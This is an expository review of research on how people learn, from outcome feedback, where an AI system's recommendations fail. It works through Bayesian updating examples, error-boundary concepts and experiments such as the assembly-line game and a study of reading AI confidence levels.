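# How users learn where an AI fails by seeing whether its recommendations were right

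## What users have to learn about an AI's failures

People who use an AI system repeatedly can learn which kinds of case it gets wrong, provided they find out afterwards whether its answers were correct. Someone who knows only that the system is right nine times in ten cannot tell which of its answers to double-check. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and management science study how people learn where an AI fails, mostly through experiments in which participants make a series of decisions with an AI's advice. In some of these experiments, participants also see how each decision turned out.

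### The decision cycle

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the example of a doctor who decides which patients to offer a place in a special outpatient programme. Places are expensive, so they should go to people who would otherwise be back in hospital within 30 days. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) predicts who will be readmitted and suggests whether to offer a place. The same cycle repeats with every patient. The AI suggests an action, the doctor makes the decision, and a result may come back that she can learn from. Whether the result is good or bad depends on what she did, what would have been best, and how much time or money the decision took.

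The AI's recommendation is the action it proposes, which the doctor may accept or override. Reliance means accepting the recommendation, so a doctor who says she distrusts the classifier but follows it anyway is relying on it. Outcome feedback is information the doctor gets after the decision about whether the recommendation was correct. Over many patients, she builds a mental model, which is her idea of when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Ideally, her mental model would match the AI's failure regions, which are describable sets of cases where it is wrong more often than elsewhere.

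The research literature calls the line around such a region the error boundary. It separates the patients the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, whereas the decision boundary separates the patients for whom the classifier recommends a place from those for whom it does not. A doctor could therefore predict all of the classifier's recommendations without knowing which are mistaken. In the notation of Bansal and colleagues, a model *h* recommends the action *h(x)* for a case *x*, and the error boundary is a function *f* that takes *x* and *h(x)* and returns "true" if that action is correct and "false" if it is not.

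In its simplest form, the user's mental model is also a function that returns "true" or "false", but its input is *x′*, the features the user can see. These often differ from the features the AI uses. The doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may use recent test results that she has not looked at. If the AI's errors depend on a feature she doesn't see, it will be right about some patients and wrong about others who look the same to her, so its errors will seem random even though they are systematic.

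### Accuracy and the location of failures

Suppose two classifiers each give the correct recommendation for 900 of 1,000 patients. Classifier A's errors are spread randomly across the patients. Classifier B is wrong for all 100 young patients with low blood pressure and right for everybody else. There are only two options for each patient, so overriding a recommendation means choosing the other option.

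If the doctor overrides classifier A for any 100 patients, she can expect to correct about 10 errors and replace about 90 correct recommendations with wrong ones, so her wrong decisions rise from 100 to about 180. Unless she has independent evidence about a patient, her best policy with A is to accept every recommendation. With B, she can get all 1,000 decisions right by overriding it for 100 patients she can identify from their records. Both classifiers are 90% accurate, so she can't work out which policy to follow from accuracy alone. These numbers are invented, but in the assembly-line experiments that Bansal and colleagues ran in 2019, AIs with identical accuracy also led to different joint performance, depending partly on how simple their errors were to describe.

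Most real systems probably lie somewhere between A and B, with regions in which they are wrong more often but not always. The doctor then also needs to know how accurate her own judgement is. Say the classifier is right for 60% of young patients with low blood pressure, and she would be right for 55% of them without it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should accept its advice even in this region, where it does worst. In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) treat this knowledge as a separate mental model called complementarity awareness, an understanding of where one's own abilities exceed the AI's and where they fall short. Their example is an engineer whose AI flags a fault in a factory because the temperature dropped suddenly and then rose gradually. She recognises the pattern of windows opened in winter and dismisses the alert.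 To do this, she needs to know both what triggered the alert and that she can interpret this pattern better than the AI can.

### Mental models that are too broad or too narrow

Bansal and colleagues call a user's mental model over-generalised if it puts too many cases into the failure region, and over-fitted if it puts in too few. With an over-generalised model the user rejects good advice (a false override), and with an over-fitted one she accepts bad advice (a false accept). To see the effect of each with classifier B, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 patients are young, and that women make up half of the young patients and half of those with low blood pressure.

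| Whom the doctor overrides for | Overrides | Bad advice accepted | Good advice rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Young patients with low blood pressure (correct) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All young patients (too broad) | 300 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Young women with low blood pressure (too narrow) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All young women (too broad and too narrow) | 150 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

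On these numbers, a doctor who has correctly noticed that the classifier has trouble with young patients does worse than one who has noticed nothing. That ranking depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If overriding the classifier means examining the patient more closely, and not simply doing the opposite of what it recommends, an overly broad model of its failures wastes time but does little other harm. And where accepting bad advice is much more dangerous than rejecting good advice, a model that is too broad may be better than one that is too narrow.

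Users also discover the two mistakes differently. A doctor whose model is too narrow keeps accepting recommendations that turn out badly, and she can learn from each surprise. If her model is too broad, she can discover this only by finding out that recommendations she rejected were correct, and whether she finds out depends on the feedback she gets.

### Complete, selective, delayed and absent feedback

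Under complete feedback, the user learns after every decision whether the recommendation was correct, whatever she decided. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave participants complete feedback by showing them, after each question, the AI's answer, their own answer if they had given one, and the correct answer. They point out that people get nearly complete feedback in some everyday uses, such as when they run a piece of code or check a claim against its citation.

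Feedback is selective when the user's own choice determines whether she gets it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, a theoretical analysis, uses biopsies as its example. A doctor learns whether the machine was right about a patient only if she performs the biopsy, so she gets no feedback when she turns down a recommended one.

Delayed feedback comes long after the decision, or only after a series of decisions. The readmission doctor has to wait up to 30 days, and by then she has seen many other patients. Parakh and Feigh (2026) built a naval strategy game for their experiment in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Players allocated aircraft minute by minute on the advice of two AIs, and after a loss they often blamed the wrong decision or the wrong adviser.

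Sometimes users get no feedback on whether a recommendation was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of historical, interpersonal and political questions, which are never decisively resolved. The paper adds that feedback may also be hard to interpret. For example, a job application can fail for many reasons besides the chatbot's advice. Similarly, when the readmission doctor gives a programme place to a patient the classifier rated high-risk, and he stays well, she can't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the programme worked.

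Most experiments on AI advice have given participants no feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AIs and the two together. Only 10 had any condition with outcome feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials with no feedback and no practice. Its participants had little chance to learn where the AI failed, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what people could learn with better information.

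### How researchers measure the learning

One way to measure learning is to watch what users do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes measures of whether people accept or reject the advice, how often they drop their own answer for the AI's, and how far they shift a numerical estimate towards it. But a count of overrides doesn't show whether users can tell correct advice from incorrect advice until researchers sort the overrides by whether the advice was correct.

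*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates overrides of correct advice from overrides of incorrect advice, for an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and 20.8 of those 30.5 percentage points were rejections of correct advice. They overrode about 28% of the correct recommendations and 39% of the incorrect ones, so they did only somewhat better than someone overriding at random. The experiment also shows how decisions can improve without any better sense of where the errors lie. Participants in one condition followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of incorrect advice; in another the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The second group relied on the AI appropriately more often overall (about 67% of trials against 62%), but only because it accepted more advice of every kind from an AI that was usually right, and accepting all of the advice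 would have raised that figure to 75%.

Researchers can also ask users to predict the AI's performance. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants estimated an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more the closer they came. An estimate for a whole round shows how often users expect the AI to be right, but not where they expect it to be wrong. Han and colleagues' own experiment tests whether users can tell where the AI fails. Participants received French speech with a machine translation into English, and for each sentence chose between keeping the translation and requesting a professional one. A perfect passage was worth 12 points. Replacing one sentence of four reduced that to nine, replacing two reduced it to six, and missing an error that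 mattered lost the participant six points. A user with a poor idea of where the translations fail therefore loses points by replacing sentences that were fine or by keeping one that was not.

Stated beliefs and trust ratings are easier to collect. After every trial, Biswas and colleagues asked participants how likely the AI was to be right on the next one, from 0 to 100, and how much they agreed that they trusted the system, from 1 to 5. Participants answered both questions before seeing the next case, so neither answer could show that they expected trouble with one kind of case. Parakh and Feigh asked players directly which situations had led each AI to give wrong suggestions. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), users worked with an assistant that judged from videos whether blood vessels were stalled or flowing. Afterwards, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they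 knew what types of error it made. Two of the three versions of the assistant were designed to err more often on one kind of vessel, but 21 of the 33 people who used them thought that the assistant erred equally on both.

These measures often disagree, in part because they measure different things. Trust is an attitude to a system as a whole, while reliance is a choice about one case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) did so, including one who called AI terrible at mathematics but said it was the only option at two in the morning. Biswas and colleagues also found that, among people with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, those more confident in their own ability handed over fewer decisions.

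Users' reports of their beliefs are a coarse measure of what they learn. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data from their experiment and found that 67.3% of the belief reports did not change at all after feedback. Some of those participants may have learned nothing, and others may have changed their minds too little to bother moving a slider, but the data cannot separate the two.

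Users' ratings of an AI can also reflect its errors even when their behavior does not. Jones and colleagues had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot, without telling them the correct answers as they went. The chatbot argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions with some students, and on none of them with others. The second group rated it as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but on the fifth question it still persuaded 89% of them to accept its answer, against 90% of the first group.

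Overrides, sorted by kind of case and by whether the advice was correct, are probably the best evidence of whether users have learned where an AI fails. But a user may reject a bad recommendation because she already knows the answer, without having learned anything about the AI. This happened in the same chatbot experiments. On the first question, before the chatbot had a track record, students whom it contradicted switched to its answer 84% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 57% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. To separate that kind of knowledge from learning about the AI, researchers have to follow the same users over many cases and plot a learning curve, which shows how their decisions or predictions change as they see more outcomes. If overrides gradually become more common inside the failure region and rarer elsewhere, the outcomes are the likely cause.

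## How many outcomes it takes to locate a failure region

To judge how well people learn where an AI fails, researchers need to know how much people could have learned from the outcomes they saw. The usual standard is an ideal learner, who remembers every outcome and updates her beliefs exactly by the rules of probability. She may need only a dozen outcomes to find the failure region if the AI always fails inside it and never outside it, but if the errors are partly random, she may still have only a rough estimate of the region after a hundred.

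### Updating a belief about accuracy

Suppose the doctor in the readmission example wants to know how often the classifier is right about one kind of patient. She starts with some expectation, and each outcome should move it. To calculate how far, Biswas and colleagues used the Beta–Bernoulli model, which treats the starting belief as a record of imagined past cases:

posterior mean = (S × prior mean + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

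The prior mean is the accuracy a doctor expects beforehand, S is the number of imagined cases behind that expectation, and the posterior mean is the accuracy she should expect after seeing the outcomes. If she expects 90% accuracy with S = 10, she reasons as if she had already seen nine correct recommendations and one wrong one. Her estimate should fall to 9/11, or 82%, if the next recommendation is wrong, and rise to 10/11, or 91%, if it is right. With S = 100, the same error would lower her estimate only to 89%. The formula uses totals, so the order of the outcomes doesn't matter.

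Biswas and colleagues inferred S by asking participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. In the model the gap between the two replies equals 1/(S + 1), so replies of 91% and 82% imply an S of about 10. In their later reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues used S values estimated this way for 440 of the 720 combinations of participant and task. For most of the others they assumed S = 10, and they repeated the analysis with 5 and 20 to check that the choice did not drive the results. (Participants moved their beliefs about half as far as the model prescribes.)

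### An example with two types of patient

Suppose the classifier is wrong for 30% of type A patients, who make up a fifth of all patients, and for 5% of type B patients. It is then 90% accurate overall. Among 20 patients, four of type A and 16 of type B, the doctor can expect 1.2 errors on type A and 0.8 on type B. An error is six times as likely for a type A patient, but type B patients are four times as common, so the two types produce similar numbers of errors.

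The chance that all four type A recommendations are right is 0.7⁴, or 0.24. The chance of at least one error among the 16 type B patients is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 0.56. So in about 13% of such runs (0.24 × 0.56), the doctor will have seen errors only in type B, the safer type. In another 11% she will have seen no errors at all. Even with perfect records, about a quarter of doctors would therefore have no sign after 20 patients that type A is the problem.

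A more typical run contains one error of each type. If the doctor began with a belief of 90% and S = 10 for both types, she should now believe that the classifier is right for 86% of type A patients and 92% of type B patients, while the true figures are 70% and 95%. She should also think it only about 73% likely that the classifier is less accurate for type A. After 100 patients, with six errors among 20 of type A and four among 80 of type B, she can be more than 99% sure that it is less accurate for type A. But her belief about type A has fallen only to 77%, so she learns which type has the lower accuracy well before she learns how low it is.

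She may not need the exact rate. If she would be right about 80% of type A patients on her own, she should start deciding those cases herself once her estimate of the classifier's accuracy on them drops to 80%. At the average rate of errors, that happens after ten type A patients, or about 50 patients in all. The classifier will have been wrong about three of those ten, and she would have been wrong about two, so relying on it while she learns leads to about one extra mistake.

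The beliefs above are single numbers, but after a few outcomes the uncertainty around them is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend calculating the range of plausible accuracies from the Beta distribution when the sample is small. If a learner starts out thinking every failure rate is equally likely and then sees one error in four cases, the 95% range for the failure rate is 5% to 72%.

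### What a run without errors rules out

When every recommendation in a sample was right, the textbook margin of error for a proportion shrinks to zero, which, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, wrongly suggests certainty. A better calculation uses the chance of *n* correct recommendations in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the AI fails at a rate *p*. For large *n*, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Under the resulting "rule of three", *n* cases without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

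According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the AI will be used for. The trials may not resemble those cases if the user sees outcomes only for advice she followed.

The rule applies separately to each kind of case. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, gives the example of age and gender subgroups in a drug trial. If the classifier has been right about 60 patients in a row, its overall failure rate is probably below 5%. But if only 12 of them were type A, its failure rate for type A could still be as high as 22%. After four type A patients the limit is 53%. (For such short runs 3/*n* is too high, so these figures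 come from the exact formula.)

The 22% is an upper limit on the type A failure rate, though, not a best guess. If the doctor treated it as a best guess, and would be wrong about 20% of those patients herself, she would start overriding a classifier that had just been right 12 times out of 12. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them to make decisions, and recommends putting everything one knows into the prior. With a prior of 90% and S = 10, the doctor would expect a failure rate of 4.5% after those 12 successes. If she had no opinion beforehand, her estimate would still depend on how she represented that. Starting with two imagined cases, one right and one wrong, gives 7.1%, while starting with a single imagined case split evenly between right and wrong gives 3.8%.

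The rule also assumes that the number of cases was fixed in advance. A doctor who keeps checking until she has seen 29 correct recommendations in a row will eventually see them even if the classifier is wrong for 10% of patients. On average, this takes about 200 patients. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem for developers, who test a system repeatedly and stop when the results look good enough. Its method gives an upper limit that stays valid no matter when the developer stops.

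Li and colleagues put a limit on the chance that the next case brings a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. Suppose that over 100 tasks a coding assistant leaks a password once, deletes a database once and calls an outdated library three times. Two kinds occurred once, so the estimated chance that the next task brings a new kind is 2%. A user who has correctly located one failure region can still encounter failures in another that they didn't expect.

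Users take longer to learn where a more accurate AI fails. With the failure rates in the two-type example, the doctor sees her first type A error after about 17 patients on average. If an update cuts both rates tenfold, to 3% and 0.5%, type A is still six times as risky, but the first type A error now takes about 167 patients. She needs roughly as many errors as before to see the pattern, so learning it takes about ten times as long. Many users would stop using the system, or get an updated version of it, before they had seen enough errors.

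### Ruling out candidate rules

So far the doctor has known that patients come in two types and has only had to compare them, but users usually have to discover which features matter. Bansal and colleagues studied this with the assembly-line game, in which an AI judges whether objects are defective and its errors follow a rule such as "small and circular".

Suppose each object is small or large, red or blue, and circular or square. There are three pairs of features and four combinations of values for each pair, which makes 12 possible two-feature rules. If the AI fails exactly when one of these rules holds, a single error on a small red circle leaves three candidates: "small and red", "small and circular" and "red and circular". A second error, on a small blue circle, shows that colour is irrelevant and leaves only "small and circular".

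Correct recommendations also eliminate rules. After the error on the small red circle, a correct answer for a small red square rules out "small and red", and one for a large red circle rules out "red and circular". The learner has found the rule from one error and two successes.

With six features there are 60 two-feature rules. One error leaves 15, and a second error on an object that differs in one feature leaves 10. Later errors usually differ from the first in several features, so they eliminate more rules. If all objects are equally common and the learner uses only the errors, she needs about 12 objects on average to find the rule with three features, and about 18 with six. Six features give five times as many rules as three, but a learner with perfect memory needs only about 50% more outcomes. If people do much worse with six features, it is probably because they can't keep track of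 the errors, since the outcomes contain enough evidence.

A failure region is harder to locate when the rules behind it are more complicated. Bansal and colleagues describe a classifier that fails for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure. If the AI can fail under either of two rules, there are 66 possible pairs of rules with three features. The first error leaves 30 pairs and the second leaves 15. If the AI failed under only one rule, two errors would be enough to identify it.

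Elimination also fails, for a different reason, when errors are random. In one version of the game, the AI failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on none of the others. Every error still proves that the rule covers that object, but a correct answer for a small circle no longer rules out "small and circular", because the AI would get 15% of small circles right under that rule. In another version, the AI also failed on 15% of the objects outside the rule, so no single outcome can rule anything out. If all objects are equally common, about 35% of the errors fall outside the region, because three quarters of the objects do. After the same two errors, on a small red circle and a small blue one, the ideal learner should give "small and circular" a probability of only 52%.

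In that version, an error on an object multiplies the odds of a rule that covers it, compared with a rule that doesn't, by 5.7, and a correct answer divides them by 5.7. Starting from even odds, two outcomes that favor the same rule make its odds 32 to 1, and a third that favors the other rule brings them back to 5.7 to 1. The classifier with two types of patient gives weaker evidence overall. An error is six times as likely for a type A patient as for a type B patient, but a correct recommendation is 0.74 times as likely, so it is only weak evidence. Errors provide most of the information, and the classifier makes one for only one patient in ten.

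### Pooled and separate tallies

A user who doesn't yet know which features matter must also decide how finely to sort the outcomes. She can pool them all into one tally, which quickly gives a stable figure but hides any failure region. Or she can keep a separate tally for each kind of case, which will eventually show every difference between them but starts out with very few outcomes in each. The table compares these options for the two types of patient, using the typical distance (root-mean-square error) between the estimated and true failure rates, in percentage points.

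| How the doctor estimates the failure rate | Type A, 20 patients | Type A, 100 patients | Type B, 20 patients | Type B, 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tally for all patients | 21.0 | 20.2 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| A separate tally for each type | 22.9 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Separate tallies, each starting from 90% with S = 10 | 15.7 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

*The patient numbers are totals for both types together, a fifth of them type A.*

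After 20 patients, the pooled tally is slightly better even for type A, although it is aimed at the wrong number. A separate tally of four outcomes swings too widely to be of much use. The separate tally overtakes it after about five type A patients, and by 100 patients it is twice as accurate. Starting each tally from a shared expectation beats both, because the formula leans on that expectation while outcomes are few and on the tally once there are many. (It helps here that 90% is the classifier's true overall accuracy.)

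The best value of S depends on how much the AI's accuracy differs between kinds of case. Bowyer and colleagues use a model in which a single number, equivalent to S, describes how closely accuracy on each kind follows overall accuracy. A learner can estimate that number from the kinds she has already tallied. If their accuracies differ widely, she should use a small S for the next kind, so that its own outcomes count for more.

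Separate tallies for each group soon have too little data as the groups get narrower. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) sorted 5,000 patients by race, age and gender to evaluate a program that predicts readmission. The sample included 620 women over 80, but only six of them were Hispanic, and eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten patients. Their method lets groups that have a feature in common, such as age, share evidence, and it was much more accurate for small groups than separate tallies. A doctor who suspects that the program has trouble with older patients in general is also combining evidence from groups of similar age.

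Sharing evidence between similar types of task can help more than pooling all of them. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 outcomes each. Estimates made separately for each type were off by about 8.2 percentage points, and pulling them all towards a common average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when Kawano and colleagues also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which types of task belonged to the same benchmark. A user who already has a good idea of which tasks are hard for AI systems could likewise locate a failure region from fewer outcomes.

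## Learning curves when every outcome is shown

People who see every outcome can learn where an AI fails, at least when its failures follow one simple rule. But they learn more slowly than an ideal learner would, and some never find the rule. The clearest evidence comes from two online experiments with artificial tasks, in which the researchers decided when the AI would fail. Experiments with more natural material, such as photographs and medical videos, have given mixed results.

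### The assembly-line game

In the game that Bansal and colleagues built, objects move along a production line and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player either accepts it or presses a "compute" button, which supplies the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues generated the rule for defects at random, so players cannot judge the objects themselves. The only useful thing they can learn is when to distrust Marvin.

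A player earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing. If Marvin is right about an object with probability *p*, accepting its recommendation is worth 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, or 20*p* − 16. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8, so a player should accept if she thinks Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right, and otherwise compute.

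Suppose Marvin fails on small circles and nothing else, and a quarter of the objects are small circles. On average, a player who accepts everything loses 1 cent per round, one who computes everything breaks even, and one who knows the rule and computes only for small circles earns 3 cents. Someone who knows only that Marvin is right 75% of the time can do no better than break even, so players earn more by learning where Marvin fails.

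Players earned nothing for computing the answer, whether Marvin was right or wrong, so after pressing the button, they could learn about Marvin only by comparing its recommendation with the computed answer.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. To remove people who weren't making an effort, they discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, which left about 19 per version. They measured learning by regret, which is how much less a player earned in a round than she would have if she had known exactly when Marvin fails. Regret is 16 cents when she accepts a wrong recommendation and 4 cents when she computes although Marvin is right. Average regret fell as the game went on, and it was highest in rounds where Marvin was wrong.

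One worker's record shows that she learned in stages where Marvin failed. The objects had three visible features, and Marvin failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, she began to override Marvin for small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. After several more mistakes, she began to override it for those too. She then accepted another wrong recommendation on a small red circle before she started treating all small circles alike. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45, about halfway through the game, and none after she learned the full rule.

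The ideal learner would need about 12 objects to find a rule like this one. This worker took much longer, apparently because she treated small red circles and small blue ones as separate exceptions and partly forgot the first while learning the second. Bansal and colleagues chose her as an illustration, so other workers may have learned differently.

Players earned less when Marvin's failures followed two rules, such as "red and square, or small and circular", than when they followed one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. With the number of visible features held constant, though, players earned more when the rule mentioned more of them, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific. Because some features may be more noticeable than others, they gave different players equivalent rules, such as "blue and circular" in place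 of "red and square".

In other versions, the errors were partly random. When Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and on none of the others, the share of workers who chose the best action rose to 100% over time. But when it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, that share stayed close to 50% throughout.

The errors outside the region make the evidence much harder to interpret, which may be why these workers did not improve. But the errors also made the rule less valuable. Marvin was now right for 85% of the objects outside the region, just above the 80% needed to break even, so accepting its advice there earned 1 cent on average instead of 4. If a quarter of the objects fit the rule, knowing it was worth 0.75 cents per round, compared with 3 cents in the other versions. Even a player who knew the rule would typically need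 about 140 outcomes from outside the region to be confident that Marvin was more than 80% accurate there. Some workers may have computed nearly everything because they had little to gain from accepting. A smaller penalty for accepting wrong advice would make it easier to tell whether they had failed to find the region or had just been cautious.

### Learning to read the AI's confidence

Many AI systems report a confidence level with each recommendation. A user can then use that number to describe where the AI fails, for example "it is usually wrong when it reports less than 75%". Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn such a rule from outcomes.

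The 200 participants watched one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence, and the participant judged whether the AI was correct. Participants immediately saw whether their judgement was right, and earned a cent if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful cue. The AI was correct 50% of the time, so nobody could beat chance by always trusting or always distrusting it.

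Each participant completed 50 trials with one of four versions of the AI. In the table, the typical confidence is the median.

| AI's stated confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
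| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

A participant who knew the best cut-off for her version could have judged 97% of trials correctly, and people came fairly close in the first three versions. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first. By the last ten trials they accepted only 19% of them, while still recognising 92% of its right answers. They had therefore become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. In the reversed version, participants started below chance because they took high confidence as a sign that the AI was right.

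Li and Steyvers explain these curves with a model of how a participant's beliefs change from trial to trial. The model first converts the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into the accuracy that the participant expects, *v*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The term log(*c* / (1 − *c*)) is the log-odds of *c*. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. On the log-odds scale, expected accuracy is a straight line with intercept *b* and slope *w*. The intercept is the participant's baseline trust, which determines how accurate she expects the AI to be when it reports 50%. The slope is her sensitivity to its confidence. If *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, she expects the AI's accuracy to equal its reported confidence. If *w* is 0, she ignores its confidence, and if *w* is negative, she expects it to be less accurate when it is more confident. On average, participants started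 with *b* at about 0.6 and *w* at about 0.7, so they expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50%.

After each trial, the participant compares the outcome with her expectation. The outcome *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the prediction error is

δ = *g* − *v*

Both beliefs then change in proportion to that error:

new *b* = *b* + α<sub>b</sub> × δ

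new *w* = *w* + α<sub>w</sub> × δ × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, from 1970s research on conditioning. The learning rates α<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>w</sub> lie between 0 and 1 and control how far each belief moves. Each has one value for trials when the AI was right and another for trials when it was wrong, so every participant has four learning rates. Because the last equation includes the log-odds, a failure at high confidence lowers *w* and a failure at low confidence raises it. An outcome at exactly 50% confidence leaves *w* unchanged.

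For the overconfident AI, Li and Steyvers estimated α<sub>b</sub> at 0.46 after failures and 0.29 after successes, and α<sub>w</sub> at 0.05 after failures and 0.55 after successes. Take a participant who starts with both *b* and *w* at 0.6. When the AI reports 90% confidence, she expects it to be right 87% of the time. If it is wrong, *b* falls to 0.20 and *w* to 0.50. The accuracy she expects then drops from 87% to 79% at 90% confidence, and from 65% to 55% at 50% confidence. If the AI had been right, *b* would have risen only to 0.64, but *w* to 0.75. A confident failure therefore mostly reduces her trust in the AI as a whole, while a confident success mostly makes her pay more attention to its confidence.

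With the underconfident AI, the pattern reversed. Baseline trust changed more after successes (0.51 against 0.14), and sensitivity changed more after failures (0.49 against 0.04). Li and Steyvers conclude that people give the most weight to the outcomes that best reveal how the AI's confidence is distorted. But participants did not know at the start which version they had, and each learning rate is a single value fitted to the whole session, so the estimates can't show when people began to weigh outcomes differently or whether they did so deliberately.

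By trial 50, baseline trust in the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9. Sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in all three versions where higher confidence meant higher accuracy. A participant with these values expects the overconfident AI to be right more often than not when it reports confidence above about 66%. Her cut-off would have been about 27% at the start, and the best cut-off was 75%.

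For an ideal learner, *w* would be 8 in these versions, because the AI's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers. The participants' lower values don't necessarily mean that they held weaker beliefs. In the model, someone who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right calls it correct on 80% of such trials, although calling it correct every time would score higher. A participant who knows the rule but sometimes presses the wrong key will therefore look unsure of it. The model's predictions matched participants' judgements on 75% of trials.

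### People who did not learn

Li and Steyvers classified participants as learners if they judged more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. By this standard, 44% of those in the reversed version did not learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. Learners and non-learners both began by treating high confidence as a good sign. By the end, the average *w* was −2.15 among learners and 0.01 among non-learners. On average, the non-learners had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned that it was a bad one.

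The two groups differed mainly in how fast they changed *w*. After failures, its learning rate averaged 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. After successes, the rates were 0.14 and 0.04. Suppose a participant starts with both *b* and *w* at 0.6, and the AI reports 80% confidence but is wrong. This single failure reduces *w* to 0.04 at the learners' rate, but only to 0.58 at the non-learners' rate. The learning rates for baseline trust were similar in both groups, so the non-learners still revised their estimate of how often the AI was right, but they were slow to revise their idea of when it was right.

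These learning rates describe the difference between the groups but don't really explain it, because Li and Steyvers estimated them from the same answers they used to divide people into learners and non-learners. The non-learners may have been inattentive, dismissed the pattern as a coincidence, or never considered that a confident AI could be less accurate.

The 60% cut-off is also imprecise. Someone who guesses on all of the last 20 trials has a 13% chance of counting as a learner, and someone whose true accuracy is 70% has a 23% chance of counting as a non-learner. The 44% is therefore a rough estimate, but the gap between the reversed version and the others is too large for misclassification to explain.

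Average accuracy in the reversed version was 69%. If the non-learners were guessing, the learners must have reached about 84%, almost as high as in the other versions. The data fit better with a little over half of the participants having learned the reversed rule well and the rest hardly at all than with everyone having partly learned it.

Averages can also hide the timing of learning. Suppose 50 people start by guessing, and on each trial one more of them discovers the rule and makes no mistakes afterwards. Over 50 trials, their average accuracy would rise in a straight line from about 50% to 100%, although nobody improved gradually. The worker who learned about small circles improved in a few distinct steps. Li and Steyvers' model, which adjusts two numbers after every trial, reproduces the smooth average curves, but people making sudden discoveries at different times could produce similar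 ones. Researchers could distinguish gradual from sudden learning by fitting a model of each to each person's answers.

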